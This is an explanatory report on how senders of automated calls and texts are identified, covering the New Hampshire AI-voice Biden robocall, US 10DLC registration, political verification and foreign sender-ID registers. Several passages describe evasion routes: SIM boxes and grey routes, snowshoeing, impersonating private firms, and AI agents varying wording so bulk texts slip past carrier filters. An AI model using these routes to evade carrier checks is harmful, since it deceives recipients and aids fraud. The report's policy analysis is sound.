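# Sender identification rules for automated calls and messages, and whether they can work for AI agents

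## What it means to identify the sender of an automated message

Sender identification rules are laws, regulations and industry procedures for finding out who is behind an automated phone call, text message or email. Phone companies, regulators and election authorities designed most of them for robocalls, which play a recorded or artificial voice, and robotexts, which software sends in bulk. Lawful users include schools announcing closures, pharmacies telling customers that a prescription is ready, political campaigns, charities and pollsters. Fraudsters also use them, and can reach very large numbers of strangers under someone else's name and number. AI agents, which are AI systems that can choose for themselves whom to contact and what to write, have only recently started using these channels.

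### Volumes and losses

People in the United States received an estimated 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, about 13 each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). The estimate comes from YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, and includes lawful reminders as well as fraud.

Robocall volume has changed little in years. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*, which draws on the same index, reports about 50 to 55 billion calls a year over five years, with 52.5 billion in 2025. The volume may have fallen slightly since then. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) puts the latest twelve months at 48.7 billion, the lowest twelve-month total since November 2022. Texts are harder to count. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate by Robokiller, another blocking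 app, that robotexts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023, but Robokiller changed hands in 2024 and has collected no data since.

Americans reported losing over $3.5 billion in 2025 to imposter scams, in which a fraudster poses as a bank, a government agency or someone else the victim trusts. The Congressional Research Service notes that these scammers most often made contact by text. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received more than a million reports of these scams that year and attributed part of a 40 percent rise in government impersonation to fake messages about unpaid road tolls (FTC, 2026).

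The loss figure is only a rough guide to the harm from automated messages. It includes scams that began with an email, a social media post or a search result, as the FTC points out, and some that began with a live human caller. But many victims never report anything, and reported fraud losses are a fraction of the real ones, according to an FTC official cited in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

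### From the sender to the handset

A call usually passes through several companies between the person who wants it made and the phone that rings. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, reconstructed the whole route in one case. On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, 9,581 calls went out to likely voters, with an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urging them to save their vote for November.

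Steve Kramer, a political consultant, ordered the calls. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he emailed an audio file and a list of phone numbers to Voice Broadcasting, a firm that sells automated calling, and asked it to start calling at 6:15 p.m. He also told the firm which number to display. Voice Broadcasting placed the calls using services and equipment from Life Corp., a company under common ownership, and finished by 7:12 p.m.

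Life's phone company for 3,978 of the calls was Lingo Telecom, according to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024). Lingo was the originating provider, the phone company that first puts a customer's call or text on the public network. A call may then pass through one or more intermediate providers, which carry traffic between networks, before it reaches the terminating provider, which serves the recipient. A call from abroad enters through a gateway provider, a US company that takes traffic from a foreign one. Some providers are resellers with no network of their own, which can make the chain longer.

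Each provider deals directly only with its neighbours in the chain. The recipient's phone company does business with the provider that handed it the call and may know nothing about the customer who placed it. The number on the screen does not reliably identify the caller either, because caller ID is information sent with the call, and the caller can often choose it. A doctor calling from a personal phone may properly display the practice's number. Falsifying the number to disguise who is calling is known as spoofing, and US law forbids it where the purpose is to defraud or cause harm.

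A text from a business takes a similar route through different companies. For example, when a pharmacy chain texts customers that their prescriptions are ready, its software fills in a template for each customer and passes the texts to an aggregator, a company that collects messages from many businesses and delivers them to the mobile carriers. The recipient's carrier sends the text to the handset, which shows a name or number, called the sender ID, as the source. The industry calls this application-to-person (A2P) messaging because software sends the texts.

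In person-to-person (P2P) messaging, one individual texts another, and the message goes from the sender's mobile carrier to the recipient's without passing through an aggregator. US carriers register application-to-person (A2P) senders but not P2P senders, so fraudsters have a reason to make bulk texts look personal. They can do this with a SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards and sends from all of them. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) identifies SIM boxes as a source of fraudulent texts. iMessage and WhatsApp messages travel over the internet, and the FCC does not regulate those services as telecommunications.

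### Five things a rule may identify

In the simplest sense, the sender of a message is the caller ID, sender ID or email address it appears to come from. If that identifier is genuine, it shows the recipient where a reply would go.

A rule may instead identify the provider. Every US phone company must file an entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database, the FCC's register of providers and their measures against illegal calls. A regulator can use an entry to identify the company that carried a call, but not that company's customers.

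The account holder is the customer in the provider's records, the person or firm that opened the account and pays the bill. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require the provider to check the account holder's identity before giving service. An account holder may be a calling platform with hundreds of clients of its own.

The responsible party, who may not be the account holder, is the person or organisation legally answerable for the message, regardless of who or what wrote it. Election law often addresses responsibility by requiring a political message to name whoever paid for it. The responsible party is commonly also the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf somebody else acts, but the two can differ when a consultant or contractor exceeds instructions.

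Finally, a rule may require only an AI disclosure, a statement telling the recipient that a voice, text or correspondent is artificial. The QUIET Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require one in robocalls that use AI to emulate a human being.

In the New Hampshire case these five questions had five different answers:

| What a rule may identify | The New Hampshire calls |
|---|---|
| Number or address | The mobile number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with the calls |
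| Provider | Lingo Telecom, for 3,978 of the 9,581 calls |
| Account holder | Life Corp. |
| Responsible party | Steve Kramer |
| Whether a machine is speaking | Yes: an AI imitation of Biden's voice spoke all but the last sentence |

A recipient who trusted the number on the screen would have blamed Sullivan, whom Fortune (2024) identifies as its owner. She was helping to run a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot, so the calls worked against her. The number was also linked to her spouse, whose name was on the account. Kramer had found the number in public Federal Election Commission filings, which listed her as treasurer of a political committee.

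Looking up Lingo's customer would have identified Life, which supplied the equipment, but not Kramer, who wrote the message. Disclosing that the voice was artificial would not have identified Kramer either.

The payment for the recording would not have led straight to Kramer either. He had an acquaintance make the recording with commercial voice software, and his father sent the $150 fee. Kramer was also working at the time for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden, so an investigator who assumed that a consultant acts for his client might have attributed the calls to Phillips. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that Phillips denied any knowledge of the calls and disavowed them.

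Kramer and Lingo faced legal consequences for different acts. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for causing the false number to appear. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million in a separate settlement because it had vouched for a number that its customer had no right to use. Fortune quotes Lingo as saying it was "not involved whatsoever in the production of these calls". Nobody disputed this, but it did not address the charge that Lingo had vouched for the number.

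### Four methods of identification

Before sending anything, the sender registers with a carrier, registry or provider to get access to the network. It states who it is and sometimes what it plans to send. Whoever collects this information keeps it, and regulators or police can request it later. Recipients of US calls and texts normally don't see it, though some foreign registers also control the sender name that appears on the phone.

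Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are also part of identifying a sender. The FCC argues that originating providers are in the best position to stop illegal calls because they can screen customers before the first call goes out. According to the Congressional Research Service, FCC rules require phone companies to run these checks for calls, while carriers and aggregators vet business senders of texts as an industry practice.

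Authentication happens while the message is in transit. For calls, the STIR/SHAKEN system has the originating provider attach an attestation, a digitally signed statement of how well it knows the caller and the caller's right to the number. The terminating provider checks the signature and may use the attestation to decide whether to connect the call, mark it as likely spam or block it. Attestations therefore mainly inform other phone companies. The recipient sees at most a "verified" mark or a warning label, neither of which names the account holder. US text messages carry no equivalent signature because the FCC judged the available techniques too preliminary to require.

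Of the four methods, only a statement inside the message gives information directly to the recipient. Examples are the caller's name at the start of a recorded message, a disclaimer naming who paid for a political text, and an AI disclosure. A regulator who obtains a copy can also read the statement. The phone network does not check it, because authentication covers a call's routing data, not its words. The New Hampshire recording ended with Sullivan's number, which recipients could call to be removed from the list. Voice Broadcasting had added that sentence with Kramer's permission.

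Tracing starts after the message has arrived. In the United States, a consortium of phone companies called the Industry Traceback Group asks the terminating provider which company handed it the call. The group then asks that company the same question, and continues up the chain until it reaches the originating provider or can trace the call no further. This procedure, known as traceback, also works for texts, but because texts lack signatures, it depends heavily on consumer complaints and carrier reports. Phone companies and enforcement agencies see the findings, but the person who received the call may hear of them only if an agency publishes a case.

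Traceback alone leads to a provider and its customer. In New Hampshire it led to Lingo, which named its customer, Life. The FCC then used subpoenas to follow the calls from Life to Voice Broadcasting and then to Kramer, who admitted they were his. The Traceback Group's answer to the FCC is dated 31 January 2024, ten days after the calls and eight days after the primary.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can itself decide whom to contact, when, and what to say. The literature has no settled definition. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes agents more loosely, as systems that "initiate or execute actions on behalf of users", and says they can already make purchases, send emails and run code.

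A message is not the work of an agent just because it uses AI. Kramer's calls had an AI voice, but people had decided everything else in advance. Kramer wrote the script, picked the list of voters, set the hour and chose the number to display, and the software dialled. All 9,581 calls played the same recording, so anyone with one copy knew what the rest said.

Suppose a political campaign tells an agent to raise turnout among its supporters. The agent might search a voter file and decide whom to contact, a choice that an older system leaves to whoever uploads the list. It writes a separate message to each person, so the messages may have no shared wording. If a voter writes back with a question, the agent replies and can continue the conversation for days. If the voter doesn't reply, the agent may follow the text message with an email or a phone call, which involves a different set of companies,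 each with its own records of who the customer is. The campaign is the principal throughout, even if nobody on its staff chose a recipient or approved any of the wording.

Products can fall between these two cases. A clinic might supply a fixed list of patients and let software conduct each conversation freely, or a salesperson might let an agent pick the prospects but restrict it to approved wording. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers require the user to confirm an agent's plan before it acts. A person has then at least seen the plan. Without that step, someone investigating a complaint has to establish both which system acted and "under whose authority", and that authority may come from a general instruction that mentions neither the recipient nor the message.

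## How US carriers register businesses and political campaigns that send texts

US mobile carriers require a business to register before using software to send texts from an ordinary ten-digit phone number. They call the system 10DLC, short for ten-digit long code. The large carriers launched it in 2020 and appointed a company, The Campaign Registry, to keep the records. According to SignalWire, a messaging provider, these show who sent a text and what they claim to be sending, so carriers can compare the claim with the actual traffic.

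10DLC is a private system. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FCC encourages the vetting of text senders but does not require it. The standards come from CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade association. CTIA's *Messaging Principles and Best Practices* (2023) describes them as voluntary, but carriers require A2P senders to follow them to get access.

Carriers can therefore turn away a business that has broken no law. *Beyond TCPA Compliance* (Ricci, 2026) compares their requirements with the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main federal law on automated calls and texts. The Act allows some informational texts without prior express consent and does not require a privacy policy. The carriers' reviewers expect a privacy policy and documented consent for virtually all commercial texting. A rejected business may have to register again, which can add weeks.

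### Checking the business

A business usually registers through its messaging provider, which submits the forms. The provider first registers the brand, which The Campaign Registry's *CSP User Guide* (2026) defines as the company or entity the recipient believes is sending the message. For a private company, the provider enters the legal name, country of registration, tax number, address, industry and contact details. A publicly traded company must also give its website, stock symbol and exchange.

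The Campaign Registry compares a business's tax number, legal name and address with independent records. If they match, the brand becomes "verified". If they don't, the business cannot go on to the next step. This usually happens because the legal name differs from the one in federal tax records. A match shows that the company exists, but an impostor could copy these details from the company's paperwork. The Campaign Registry therefore also sends publicly traded companies a confirmation email, and it does not accept a Gmail or Outlook address.

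A verified brand can text at low volume. To send more, it can pay an outside firm for vetting, which produces a trust score from 0 to 100. Standard vetting is automated, while enhanced vetting is done by hand and looks further into matters such as lawsuits. According to The Campaign Registry, a brand can appeal if it thinks its score is too low for its size, years in business, reputation, and financial and legal history. A new but honest firm may therefore score worse than an old one. Companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large US listed companies, get the highest limits without any vetting.

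### Declaring what the texts are for

The provider next creates a registered campaign, which is a declared purpose for a set of texts. It picks the purpose from a list that includes delivery notifications, customer care and marketing, and cannot change it later. It also submits a description and sample texts, and shows how recipients agree to receive them, for example with a screenshot of a web form. Under CTIA's principles, a person's consent covers only the sender and registered campaign they gave it for. This is an industry condition, although many vendors' guides wrongly say that a federal "one-to-one" consent rule is in force.

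The Campaign Registry and the carrier behind the phone number must both approve the registered campaign. According to Orsini's *10DLC Messaging Overview & Registration*, a guide for one phone provider's customers, the first approval takes up to four business days and the second normally takes five, though a backlog can extend the second to three weeks. The provider then links phone numbers to the campaign. Each number can belong to only one campaign, so an investigator can use the number on a suspicious text to find the campaign's declared purpose and brand.

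Carriers at first let some unregistered traffic through, but according to Orsini, they would block all of it from 1 February 2025.

### What one registration costs

Suppose a regional pharmacy chain, privately owned, wants to text customers when their prescriptions are ready. Bandwidth's *Costs associated with 10DLC*, published by a large messaging provider, lists these fees:

| Step | Fee |
|---|---|
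| Brand registration | $4.50, once |
| Standard vetting (optional) | $41.50, once |
| Review of the registered campaign | $15 per review |
| Keeping a standard registered campaign open | $10 a month, for at least three months |

The chain would pay $91 for its first three months, plus the carriers' surcharge on each text. Without the optional vetting it would pay $49.50, but it could then send much less. T-Mobile sets a daily cap according to the vetting score, as Bandwidth's *T-Mobile 10DLC* explains:

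| Vetting score | Texts a day to T-Mobile customers |
|---|---|
| 75–100 | 200,000 |
| 50–74 | 40,000 |
| 25–49 | 10,000 |
| 1–24, or no vetting | 2,000 |

If the chain scores 62, it can send T-Mobile customers 40,000 texts a day. T-Mobile rejects any texts beyond that until midnight Pacific time. The cap applies to the chain's tax number, so opening more registered campaigns or using a second provider doesn't raise it. AT&T instead limits texts per minute, and Plum Voice, another provider, lists AT&T's highest limit as 3,600 a minute.

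Carriers also charge for violations. T-Mobile charges $2,000 for phishing, $1,000 for illegal content and $500 for other commercial violations. It treats content as illegal unless the content is legal under federal law and in all 50 states, so a licensed cannabis shop can be charged $1,000 for a text that its own state allows. T-Mobile charges $10,000 if it receives a complaint that a business texted from a number before anyone verified the business's right to use that number. Providers pass these charges on to the business.

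None of these registration fees would deter a fraudster who expects to steal thousands of dollars. The fraudster would find it harder to meet the requirement that a company's name, tax number and address match official records.

### The extra check for political senders

Candidates, parties and political action committees need another credential before they can text in bulk. Most get it from Campaign Verify, a non-partisan nonprofit that verifies that political senders are the committees they claim to be. The requirement has applied to 10DLC since 2021. According to Bandwidth's *Campaign Verify tokens for political messaging*, carriers extended it on 17 February 2026 to toll-free numbers and to short codes, which are five- or six-digit numbers. Verification costs $95 per election cycle, and the current credentials expire on 31 January 2027.

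The Campaign Registry's *Campaign Verify*, a set of slides from the 2021–22 election cycle, describes how political committees are verified. A federal committee submits its Federal Election Commission number, and a state, local or tribal committee submits a link to its filing with the election authority. After a staff member approves the request, Campaign Verify sends a PIN to an email address, phone number or postal address in that public filing. Once the applicant enters the PIN, Campaign Verify issues a secret code called a token, which the texting provider submits with the brand. Each token is meant for a single brand, so a committee whose consultants register separate brands needs a token for each.

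The PIN makes this a stronger check than matching a tax number. Someone who copied a committee's details from a public filing, as Steve Kramer did with the number he displayed, would still not receive the PIN. The message with the PIN includes the applicant's name so that the committee's staff can recognise the request. The procedure is also hard to automate because Campaign Verify does not let software submit requests. An AI agent might fill in the form, but it would also need access to the committee's inbox, phone or post to get the PIN.

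A verified committee has no daily cap on 10DLC texts to T-Mobile customers, so a town council candidate can send them more texts per day than a company with a perfect vetting score. For 10DLC, a committee can also get verified through Aegis Mobile, a commercial vetting firm that likewise sends a PIN to the contact in the election filing.

The Campaign Registry does not let nonprofits request political vetting if they are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3), (4), (5) or (6) of the tax code, which covers charities, advocacy groups, unions and trade associations. It relies on their tax status instead, and their political texts are subject to the ordinary caps. An advocacy group can therefore text voters about an election without a PIN check against an election filing.

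### Senders without a tax number

A small business or individual in the United States or Canada without a US employer tax number can register as a sole proprietor. The applicant gives a name, address, email and phone number. The Campaign Registry allows a sole proprietor one registered campaign on one phone number, with at most 1,000 texts a day to T-Mobile customers and 15 a minute to AT&T customers. The provider must sign an extra contract and report monthly on the traffic. Some providers, such as Bandwidth, do not support sole proprietors.

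The low limits make up for a weaker identity check, which has no tax number to match. According to Orsini, candidates for state, local or tribal office who have no employer tax number can also use this route for political texts, but only with a political credential. Federal candidates cannot use this route.

### Where person-to-person texting ends

None of this applies to person-to-person (P2P) texts, so much depends on how carriers distinguish them from A2P texts. They first did so by looking at the traffic. CTIA's 2017 principles classified texts by whether they had the attributes of "typical human operation", as Kelley Drye's *CTIA Publishes New Messaging Principles and Best Practices Guidance* reports. CTIA's *Messaging Principles and Best Practices* (2019) added that any traffic automated "in whole or in part" counted as A2P, except for a private person's own use of aids such as automatic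 replies.

The 2023 edition dropped that sentence and made the identity of the sender decisive. It replaced the term P2P with "consumer" messaging, which one private individual sends to others. A text from a business, a charity or a political campaign is "non-consumer", or A2P, even if an employee types it by hand. CTIA still publishes figures for typical consumer texting, but only as an illustration:

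| Attribute | Typical of a private individual |
|---|---|
| Rate | 15 to 60 texts a minute |
| Daily volume | Up to 1,000, and rarely more than a few hundred |
| Recipients | Up to 100 per message, and typically about 10 |
| Balance | Roughly one text received for each one sent |
| Repetition | No more than 25 repetitive texts |
| Numbers | One number per person |

Texts sent by a personal AI assistant may or may not count as P2P. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to find an evening when eight friends can come to dinner, and it texts them from her mobile number. These texts look like P2P traffic because she is a private individual, her friends will reply, and CTIA accepts automation that helps consumers with the "composition and sending of messages". But CTIA's only examples are automatic replies, such as "Driving now, can't talk", to someone who has made contact first. It does not say whether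 a private person's software may start a conversation.

If the same woman sells candles at weekends and the assistant texts her customers, those texts are A2P, even from the same phone. It is less clear whether texts asking forty plumbers for a quote are A2P. CTIA's definition of non-consumer messaging includes texts to a business, so these would qualify, but so would a text she typed to a plumber herself. In practice, a carrier's filter is more likely to react to forty near-identical texts than to the fact that the recipients are businesses. The assistant could avoid triggering the filter by wording each text differently.

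The equipment that sends a text also matters. Many assistants run on a company's servers and would text from an internet-based number, not from the owner's phone. Orsini's provider treats every text from its phone system as A2P, including those that other software sends through it. The private owner of such an assistant could in principle register as a sole proprietor. But she would have to declare a purpose in advance, supply sample texts and document her recipients' consent, which makes little sense for someone who wants help with errands.

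A sender-based test is sensible in principle because it depends on whom the assistant is acting for, but carriers can observe traffic much more easily than they can observe that relationship. A company's AI agent might send 300 individually worded texts a day from one number and get replies to most of them. It would stay within all of CTIA's figures and still be an A2P sender. CTIA acknowledges that conversational business texts can meet several of the consumer thresholds. The agent would be in breach if the company had not registered it, but carriers might not be able to tell this from the traffic alone.

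### Approved samples and generated texts

10DLC suits a pharmacy that fills in a template, because two or three sample messages show a reviewer almost everything that customers will receive. If an AI agent writes each text from scratch, the samples show only what the applicant expects it to write, and the applicant has presumably chosen favorable ones.

The rules do not forbid generated texts. Unlike registers abroad that make senders submit templates, 10DLC does not require each message to match an approved text. The "customer care" purpose covers all customer care interaction, which leaves room for open conversation. But reviewers want applications to be precise. The Campaign Registry's introductory guide advises applicants to make it "very clear exactly what your campaign will be used for". Konnectd's *A2P 10DLC best practices* warns that reviewers will reject an application if a sample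 message names a different business from the one on the website.

An agent can also send texts outside its declared purpose without anyone intending it. For example, a customer might reply to a prescription reminder by asking about vitamins, and the pharmacy's agent might answer with a discount code. CTIA notes that adding a coupon code to an informational text may make it promotional, and promotional texts need the customer's written consent. The pharmacy may have neither that consent nor a registered campaign that covers marketing. It could instruct the agent never to mention offers, or register a "mixed" campaign, which covers up to five purposes but leaves the carrier knowing less about what texts to expect.

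AI-generated texts are also harder to check after a campaign is approved. T-Mobile monitors registered campaigns and sends audit notices, according to Referrizer's *T-Mobile's A2P messaging guidelines*, which reproduces the carrier's code of conduct. An auditor has to judge each generated message by its meaning, and a conversation may be harmless for several messages before it turns into a sales pitch or a fraud.

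An AI agent could comply with opt-out requests better than older software. CTIA expects senders to act on these requests even when the recipient uses ordinary language, such as "please opt me out". A language model should understand most of them, including some that a program looking only for the word STOP will miss.

Generated wording undermines the identity record much less. As long as the pharmacy's agent texts from the registered number, that number can be traced to the pharmacy's brand and tax number, whatever the agent writes. 10DLC registration is therefore a more reliable guide to which company is behind an agent than to what the agent will say.

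### Results and evasion

Public evidence on whether 10DLC has reduced fraud is limited. Robokiller's robotext estimates rose while carriers were introducing the system, but they end before the general block on unregistered texts. In 2025, the first year of the block, imposter scammers still made contact most often by text. Neither figure separates registered texts from those that bypassed registration, so it is unclear whether the checks failed or fraudsters avoided them.

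Some of the carriers' rules and charges target snowshoeing, in which a sender spreads its texts over many phone numbers so that none of them attracts attention. T-Mobile limits a registered campaign to 49 numbers unless the sender justifies more, and Bandwidth lists a $1,000 charge for snowshoeing and similar techniques. The 49-number limit applies only to registered campaigns, so it does not stop someone who buys a hundred consumer SIM cards.

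Senders can exploit that gap with SIM boxes, whose texts enter the network as P2P traffic, so nobody asks for a brand or a sample message. Carriers call an unauthorised path for A2P texts a grey route. T-Mobile has a $10 charge for each A2P text sent over a P2P route, which would ruin a bulk sender, but Bandwidth reports that T-Mobile has waived it until further notice. Even if T-Mobile restored the charge, it would need an identifiable customer to bill. Carriers have to find SIM boxes through traffic patterns and complaints, and using an AI model to vary the wording and answer replies would make the traffic look more like texts between real people.

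Other fraudsters register in a real company's name. The Campaign Registry responded in August 2025 by making the confirmation email mandatory for all companies listed on a stock exchange, including those already registered, and for newly registered nonprofits. Zoho's *Attention*, a notice to the software company's customers, says the purpose was to prevent brand impersonation. Convey's *Basic Verification* also says that carriers want to stop fraudsters from misusing a brand's name. Private companies remain easier to impersonate because the Campaign Registry's July 2026 guide lets them leave the business contact email blank. An impostor who has a small firm's legal name, tax number and address may therefore not have to prove any connection with it.

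## National registers of text senders outside the United States

In many countries an organization can text under a name, such as "AusPost" or "myGov", instead of a phone number. The sender enters the name, so a fraudster can use the same one unless somebody checks it. Phones group texts by sender, so a fake text from a bank may appear in the same thread as the bank's real ones.

Several governments have responded with compulsory registers of sender names. A government regulator makes the rules for these registers, whereas 10DLC, the US system for texts from ordinary numbers, is private. Most of the registers also change what the recipient sees.

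| Country | Who must register | What happens to an unregistered text |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Any organisation that texts under a name | It arrives from "Likely-SCAM" |
| Australia | Any organisation that texts under a name | It arrives from "Unverified" |
| Ireland | Any organisation that texts under a name | It arrives from "Likely Scam" |
| United Kingdom | Nobody, though a voluntary registry exists | It arrives under the name the sender chose, unless a provider blocks it |
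| India | Any business that sends commercial texts, along with its sender names and message templates | The operator rejects it |

### Registers of names

Singapore made registration compulsory on 31 January 2023. The telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), set out the rules in *Factsheet on Full SMS Sender ID Registry Regime*. An organisation needs a Singapore business number to register a sender name, so a foreign company must first set up a local subsidiary or branch. The registry assigns names first come, first served, and may ask whether the applicant has a trademark or another legitimate claim to the name. The organisation must also send its texts through an aggregator licensed by IMDA.

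IMDA meant the "Likely-SCAM" label to last about six months. Baker McKenzie told clients in *Singapore implementation of the full SSIR regime* (2023) that blocking would follow later that year. But SGNIC, which operates the registry, states on its website that all unregistered names receive the label from 31 January 2023 onwards.

Australia's register became compulsory on 1 July 2026, and phone companies do most of the checking. The company that accepts a customer's texts must verify that the customer has "a clear and legitimate reason" to use the sender name, according to the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) in its *Australian telcos SMS Sender ID Register fact sheet* (2025). ACMA gives the example of a name that matches the customer's business name or trademark. Courts can order a phone company to pay up to A$250,000 for each breach of the rules, according to ACMA's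 *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026).

"Unverified" is a milder label than "Likely Scam", but phones group all unverified texts in a single thread, which may include scams, as ACMA explained in *Some text messages to look different from 1 July* (2026). An honest sender that forgets to register, such as a tennis club, could find its fixture list directly below a fake parcel notice.

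In Ireland, the regulator ComReg began putting a scam label on texts from unregistered names on 3 July 2025 and planned to block them from 3 October. According to ComReg's *SMS Sender ID Registry*, the regulator postponed blocking because some phone companies and aggregators still had technical faults and some registered senders were getting the label by mistake. In March 2026 ComReg decided to keep labelling for now. Registration is free, and by 20 August 2026 the register held 21,569 names belonging to 15,923 organisations.

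A Dublin sailing club had trouble registering, which ComReg presumably didn't intend. Marie Casey, a club member who works for a fraud-detection vendor, describes this in Commsrisk's *How a Sailing Club Hacked Ireland's SMS Sender ID Registry*. The club texts members its bar's opening times, which change with the tides. When the label appeared on these texts, some members thought hackers had broken in.

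To register, the club had to name the aggregator that carried its texts. Nobody at the club knew, and its software supplier did not answer, so Casey selected all 95 aggregators on the list. ComReg approved this temporarily and told the club to name the right one. In the meantime, a fraudster could have used the club's name through any of the 95. By April 2026 the club's texts were again being labelled "Likely Scam", and the club had moved to WhatsApp. Although nobody had doubted the club's identity, it failed because it could not identify a company further down the chain that it had no dealings with.

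### Texts from ordinary numbers

None of these three registers covers a text from an ordinary mobile number. Singapore exempts texts sent from a SIM card under its own number, Ireland does not register phone numbers, and Australia's rules do not affect numeric senders, according to 1Stream's *Australia mandatory information SMS Sender ID changes from 1 July 2026*.

A fraudster can text from a mobile number and claim to be the Irish postal service, or write "Hi Mam" and pretend to be the recipient's child. ComReg's *Combatting Scam SMS* (2026) calls this the "SMS gap". People in Ireland sent 2.3 billion texts in 2024, of which ComReg estimates 615 million were application-to-person. The register can therefore cover at most about a quarter of the traffic.

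Fraudsters have used the gap on a large scale. The SIM cards that Irish operators blocked in the first half of 2023, about 9,500 in all, had already sent between 38 and 46 million scam texts, an average of at least 4,000 each. Scams also come from five-digit short codes, which McBride (2026) listed as a remaining problem in *Nuisance Communications Interventions in Ireland*, a presentation for ComReg.

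ComReg wants operators to scan the content of texts, but it needs legislation for that. In April 2025 the responsible minister declined, on privacy grounds, to legislate for scanning without customers' consent. ComReg has since proposed filters that use only data about a text, such as its route, timing and frequency, and a cap on how many texts a subscriber can send. It expects fraudsters to use AI to hold convincing conversations with many people at once. A cap would slow them down however well the AI writes, although they could buy more SIM cards to get around it.

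### The United Kingdom's decision against a compulsory register

The UK regulator, Ofcom, considered a compulsory register and decided against one "at this time". In *Combatting mobile messaging scams*, published on 15 July 2026, it accepted that a register could be effective, particularly against impersonation of well-known brands. Its main objection was cost. Small businesses would have to register even though fraudsters are unlikely to imitate them.

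Respondents to Ofcom's consultation disagreed about registers abroad. The consumer group Which? argued that Australia's scheme costs less than 1 percent of the industry's annual revenue. BT, which owns a large mobile network, replied that foreign registers had been complex and expensive and had not necessarily reduced scams immediately. Which? has the stronger case on total cost, since it estimates in *Ofcom Consultation on combatting mobile messaging scams* that UK consumers lose about £65 million a year to messaging scams. But an industry-wide percentage does not show who would pay, which was Ofcom's point.

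Ofcom chose to regulate the companies that carry the texts. From 15 July 2027, the provider that takes on a business customer must check the customer's identity, compare the sender name the customer wants with that information, and monitor the customer's traffic for signs of fraud. Mobile operators must also have policies restricting protected and generic sender names. If a scam text has passed through more than one aggregator, the companies will have five working days to identify the business that sent it and stop that business from sending more.

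Without a central list to consult, each provider will make its own judgement about a name, so a careless one might accept a name that others would refuse. Ofcom tries to prevent this by making providers include the same duties in their contracts with companies further down the chain.

The UK also has a voluntary registry. The Mobile Ecosystem Forum, a trade body, runs it and charges a fee. The registry protects only the brands that join. Recipients get no warning on a text that impersonates one, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Rejected More Effective Method of Blocking UK Messaging Scams* (2026).

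### India's register of templates

Unlike the other four countries, India also controls the wording of texts. A business must register itself, each sender name (called a header in the Indian rules) and a template for each kind of text it sends. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) makes the rules, and the mobile operators carry them out.

India's identity check is unusually strict. Under the 2025 amendments, operators must physically verify a business, confirm its representative's identity with biometrics, and link the business to a unique mobile number, according to a summary by the law firm JSA (2025). Designated executives at the operator must review each header and template. A suffix on the header shows the recipient the type of message: P for promotional, S for service, T for transactional or G for government (Chronicle India, *Amendments to TCCCPR, 2018*, 2025).

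Suppose a pharmacy registers the template "Dear [name], your prescription [number] is ready for collection." The operator's system compares each text the pharmacy sends with the template and delivers it only if the fixed words match. It would reject a text that added "and vitamins are half price this week".

*Direction under section 13* (TRAI, 2025) limits the blanks in approved message templates, because a fraudster who got hold of a template could try to put a new message in them. A template can normally have up to two blanks, or three if the operator records a reason, and more only in special circumstances. Two blanks may not be next to each other, because that would make room for a longer insertion. The business must state in advance what each blank is for, and any link or callback number must come from an approved list.

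The amended regulations (TRAI, 2025) also let a business rely on consent that can reasonably be inferred from the registered template, but only while its contract with the customer lasts. An inaccurate template could therefore mislead a reviewer about both the message's content and whether the recipient consented.

VIL (2026), the mobile operator Vodafone Idea, recalls that businesses registered templates under the wrong category when charges differed between types of text, until TRAI made the charges uniform. VIL was commenting on a draft rule that would make businesses declare their automated calls in advance. It pointed out that operators have no technical means of checking what a caller says, so India cannot simply extend template checking to calls.

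### Scam figures before and after

Singapore has published the most useful figures. The best known comes from IMDA, which reported that scams by text fell 64 percent between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, according to *Singapore to tag unregistered SMS senders as likely scam*. The registry opened in March 2022, before registration was compulsory. The "Likely-SCAM" label did not appear until January 2023, so ISPreview is wrong to attribute the fall to it.

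The choice of starting quarter also exaggerates the improvement, because the last quarter of 2021 must have been far worse than the rest of that year. IMDA said texts accounted for 10 percent of scam reports in 2021 and about 8 percent in the second quarter of 2022. Multiplying those shares by the police's case totals gives roughly 600 cases in an average quarter of 2021 and 540 in the second quarter of 2022, a fall of about a tenth.

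The longer-term decline is more impressive. Ten percent of the 2021 total is about 2,400 cases. In 2025 only 450 cases began with a text, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, which also gives the totals for all scams:

| Year | Scam cases | Losses (S$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23,933 | 632.0 |
| 2022 | 31,728 | 660.7 |
| 2023 | 46,563 | 651.8 |
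| 2024 | 51,501 | 1,112.4 |
| 2025 | 37,308 | 913.1 |

Scams by text thus fell by about four-fifths while scams as a whole rose by more than half. In 2025 fraudsters made contact through social media in 10,448 cases, through messaging apps in 9,355 and by phone call in 5,477. The compulsory register probably helped make texts less useful to fraudsters, but phone companies also blocked around 40 million potential scam texts in 2025, and the police disrupted more than 105,000 mobile lines linked to scams.

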